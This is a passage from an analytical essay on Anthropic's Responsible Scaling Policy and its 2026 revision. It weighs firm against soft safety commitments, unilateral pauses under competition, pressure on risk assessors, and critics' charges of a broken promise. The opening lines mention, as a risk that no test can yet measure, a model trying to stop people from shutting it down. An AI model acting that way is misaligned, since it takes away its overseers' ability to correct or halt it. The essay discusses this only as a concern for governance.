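Hubinger thought developers could test fairly reliably what a model was able to do, but that nobody knew how to test reliably whether it would try to do something harmful, such as prevent people from shutting it down. He wanted each policy to state openly that those tests were missing, and to block scaling once they became necessary until researchers had invented them. This answers the objection that a company can't make promises about a risk it can't measure. The company can promise to wait for the test, just as a driver can promise not to take a lorry over a bridge until an engineer has inspected it, without knowing how much weight the bridge will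 bear.

It may be a very long time before a developer can measure these risks, though, and a commitment left blank until then protects nobody if the developer can proceed without filling it in. A participant in the online dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* described Anthropic's policy as basically an IOU "on the most important questions".

Hubinger expected governments to enforce these promises. Once most companies had adopted such policies, governments would make them compulsory for the reckless ones that had not. In early 2025, a reader saw no likely path to such regulation and thought Hubinger's title was right only about policies backed by it. Hubinger answered that regulation had always been the second step in the theory. In 2026, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger accepted that people should now give this theory less weight, because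 such regulation had become extremely unlikely. So far, voluntary promises have led to laws that require a framework but not a pause.

### Do firm promises change what companies do?

In 2023, Anthropic argued that competition could drive safety work if every leading company had to solve its safety problems before it could train its next model. In 2026, it counted this hoped-for "race to the top" as a partial success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had soon adopted broadly similar frameworks and some companies had added filters against bioweapons questions. But more companies published frameworks than made firm promises in them, and Google DeepMind's first framework promised very little.

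The evidence about preparation inside Anthropic is better. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak on weapons questions than it would otherwise have been. Besides the research, engineers had to run filters on live products, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and companies reselling Claude had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave safety staff something to invoke when another team's plans got in the way.

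Karnofsky led the effort to replace the pledge, so his testimony that the old policy worked is some evidence that it did. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone knew the goal was public, and that the threat of a pause contributed little. He predicts that under the new policy employees would still dislike missing a public goal, even if the only penalty were embarrassment and a bad performance review, but he admits he can't be confident in this. Anthropic has since met its goal on finding jailbreaks ahead of time, but that doesn't show what it would do about a goal that delayed a valuable model.

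### When the guess is wrong

The case for softer wording starts from how little anyone knew about the risks. Karnofsky (2024) proposes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies treat risk management as they treat products, releasing early versions and improving them. A company that does this will often find that it promised the wrong thing.

Anthropic had expected a clear line between low and high risk but found a wide grey zone. It could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Yet nine months after adopting its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. By the time laboratory studies ended, stronger models were available. A firm rule can deal with this uncertainty by requiring a developer to act as if the risk were high, as Anthropic's did. But a developer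 that halts while the risk is uncertain has little evidence to persuade others to halt.

A firm rule can also require a developer to do the wrong work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, rather than on duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that the pledge put pressure on the people who assessed the risk. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the threshold or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but the incentive gets worse as the promised response becomes more disruptive. An obvious remedy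 is to have someone else interpret the test results. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of admitting that a model had crossed the threshold, which should produce more honest reports but also means that those reports have less effect on what the company does.

Karnofsky concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. He says a runner will do a faster 5K by trying for a personal best than by trying for a world record. This is a good argument about motivation, but the 2023 pledge was also a limit. If nobody can build strong enough safeguards for a model, setting an easier target for those safeguards does not make it safe to proceed.

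Thresholds can drift as people get used to what AI can do. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had written their triggers several years earlier, and then honour them. One of its imagined triggers from 2020 is an AI that shows "some degree of agentic capabilities", which an ordinary coding assistant now does. Those who favour revision will say that this trigger was far too sensitive, while those who favour firm promises will say that people have stopped noticing a real danger. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR director Chris Painter liked the new emphasis on transparency in Anthropic's 2026 revision but feared a similar "frog-boiling" effect.

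### If one company stops and the others carry on

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

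The argument has several steps:

- The company's rivals would carry on at about the same speed, or faster.
- They would take fewer precautions than the company that paused.
- The company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence the others.
- The danger it adds by carrying on is smaller than the good it does by staying in the race.

All of these are largely empirical, and the last also requires a judgement about how much risk a company may impose on other people. The first is plausible, since the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The third is harder to judge because some safety research needs the most capable models, but a company that stopped training would still have the ones it had already built.

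The second step can undermine itself. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that a company is cautious only as long as it acts cautiously. If it matches the pace of a reckless competitor, it gives up some of what made its place in the race worth protecting. Every competitor can also use the same reasoning to justify keeping pace.

Nobody knows how governments would react to a pause. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a company that paused would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that an offer to call off the race is most credible when it comes from the leader. Williams and Freund of GovAI think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. The slowdowns of autumn 2026 show that a leading company can hold back for a while, but they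 are only weak evidence for either view because Anthropic chose its own delay and OpenAI was under legal pressure.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky described a pause that would end only when it was clear how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and thought such pauses could plausibly last for decades. He still thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and has written a private document about when that might be. But he doesn't trust anyone to define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a promise.

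Even if every step of Anthropic's argument is true, it counts only against an unconditional promise to pause. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would give a rival the lead, and checking whether the company kept it would not require measuring the risk of catastrophe.

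### What the critics say Anthropic owed

One commenter wrote that it had been "completely obvious from day one" that incentives would force Anthropic to abandon the pledge. The problem was at least foreseeable, since ARC Evals described it within a week of the first policy and proposed an exception for it. In his 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested a sentence companies could use to say that they might stop adhering to their commitments if a developer not bound by such commitments was close to building more capable models.

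Anthropic's 2023 policy contained only a narrow emergency exception. In October 2024 the company added a broader one in a footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that in the policy.

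People also relied on what they heard. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Karnofsky thinks there is at least some truth in such accounts, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that the company and many of its employees presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". This is good evidence of the impression Anthropic gave, but nobody has published an estimate of how many people took a job or gave their support because of it.

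None of this proves that Anthropic should have kept the pledge. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published, and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. These views are consistent. Someone who promises to lend a friend a car they don't own is right not to steal one to keep the promise, but they still owe the friend an apology, and the friend will be more careful next time.

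Williams and Freund also came to prefer the change, though they first reacted negatively. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the exception, but using the exception would have given it a motive to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge openly rather than do either. They were less worried than others about losing the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

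Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, stated the critics' deeper objection when he wrote that the whole point of a commitment is being able to rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". A company hardly needs a pledge to pause when it would lose little by pausing. If it drops the pledge once a competitor gets close, the pledge fails in the situation that made people want it. Anthropic's best answer is that it could never give that assurance alone, and that governments are better off knowing this than relying on a company's word.

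### Promises between firm and soft

A company can label each sentence as a commitment or an expectation, as Stein-Perlman recommended and Anthropic's current policy largely does. Labels keep readers from relying on an expectation as if it were a commitment, but they don't require the company to promise anything. The company can also reclassify difficult items as expectations, as Anthropic did with its most demanding security standard.

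A developer could also make a promise that depends on what its rivals do. In its strongest form, this works like a pledge to give money to a project only if enough other people do, so nobody risks acting alone. The default matters a great deal, because if three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, all of them can keep their word without anyone stopping. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

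Such promises also require each company to know what the others are doing. Karnofsky thinks this is very hard, especially for models that a rival uses only internally. He expects the version Anthropic adopted to do little good or harm. An inspector whom all the companies trusted could solve both problems by confirming that each was ready and telling them to stop together. But Karnofsky doubts that all the companies want such a deal, because some trailing companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

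A company could also make promises that expire. It might promise for one year not to train beyond a certain point without certain safeguards, then have to renew the promise in public or explain why it would not. It would have to guess only a year ahead, and if it could not weaken the promise during the term, it could not do so just before a model reached the limit. Shortly before its first ASL-3 release, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4, which a fixed term could have prevented. A company could still let a promise lapse just as the danger arrives, but the public would know the expiry date in advance.

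The remaining proposal is to attach firm promises to things that developers can measure. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) recommends triggers based on "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Standards bodies would agree on a list, and companies would revise their policies as they wrote safety cases at different stages of a model's development. Outsiders could check such triggers more easily. But a model can have a necessary skill without being dangerous, so these triggers would produce false alarms, as Anthropic's tests for writing simple worms probably would have. A company could reasonably promise to investigate, publish or strengthen its security when a model met one of these triggers, but promising to halt would be much more expensive.

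### Do criticism and legal duties make companies promise less?

Karnofsky gives the most direct evidence that criticism can have this effect. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. A voluntary promise binds a company only if breaking it harms the company, so if critics forgave every loosening, the next promise would not be binding.

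Critics can reduce the harm by also objecting to companies that promise little, as they did with Google DeepMind. The company later made its framework more specific, but its staff already planned to, so the criticism may not have been the cause.

The evidence that legal liability discourages firm promises is weaker. California's law gives companies a reason to write modest frameworks, and Anthropic removed its pause pledge five months after the governor signed the law. Anthropic now also keeps its policy separate from the documents it uses to meet legal requirements. But Karnofsky says he began pushing for the revision in February 2025, seven months before the law was signed, and he gives other reasons for the change. Google was also wary of commitments in 2024, before any such law existed.

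A law could remove much of the temptation by setting a minimum that companies cannot avoid through careful wording. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the EU's Code of Practice already comes close, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But the companies still make that determination themselves, at least at first, using the same uncertain tests.
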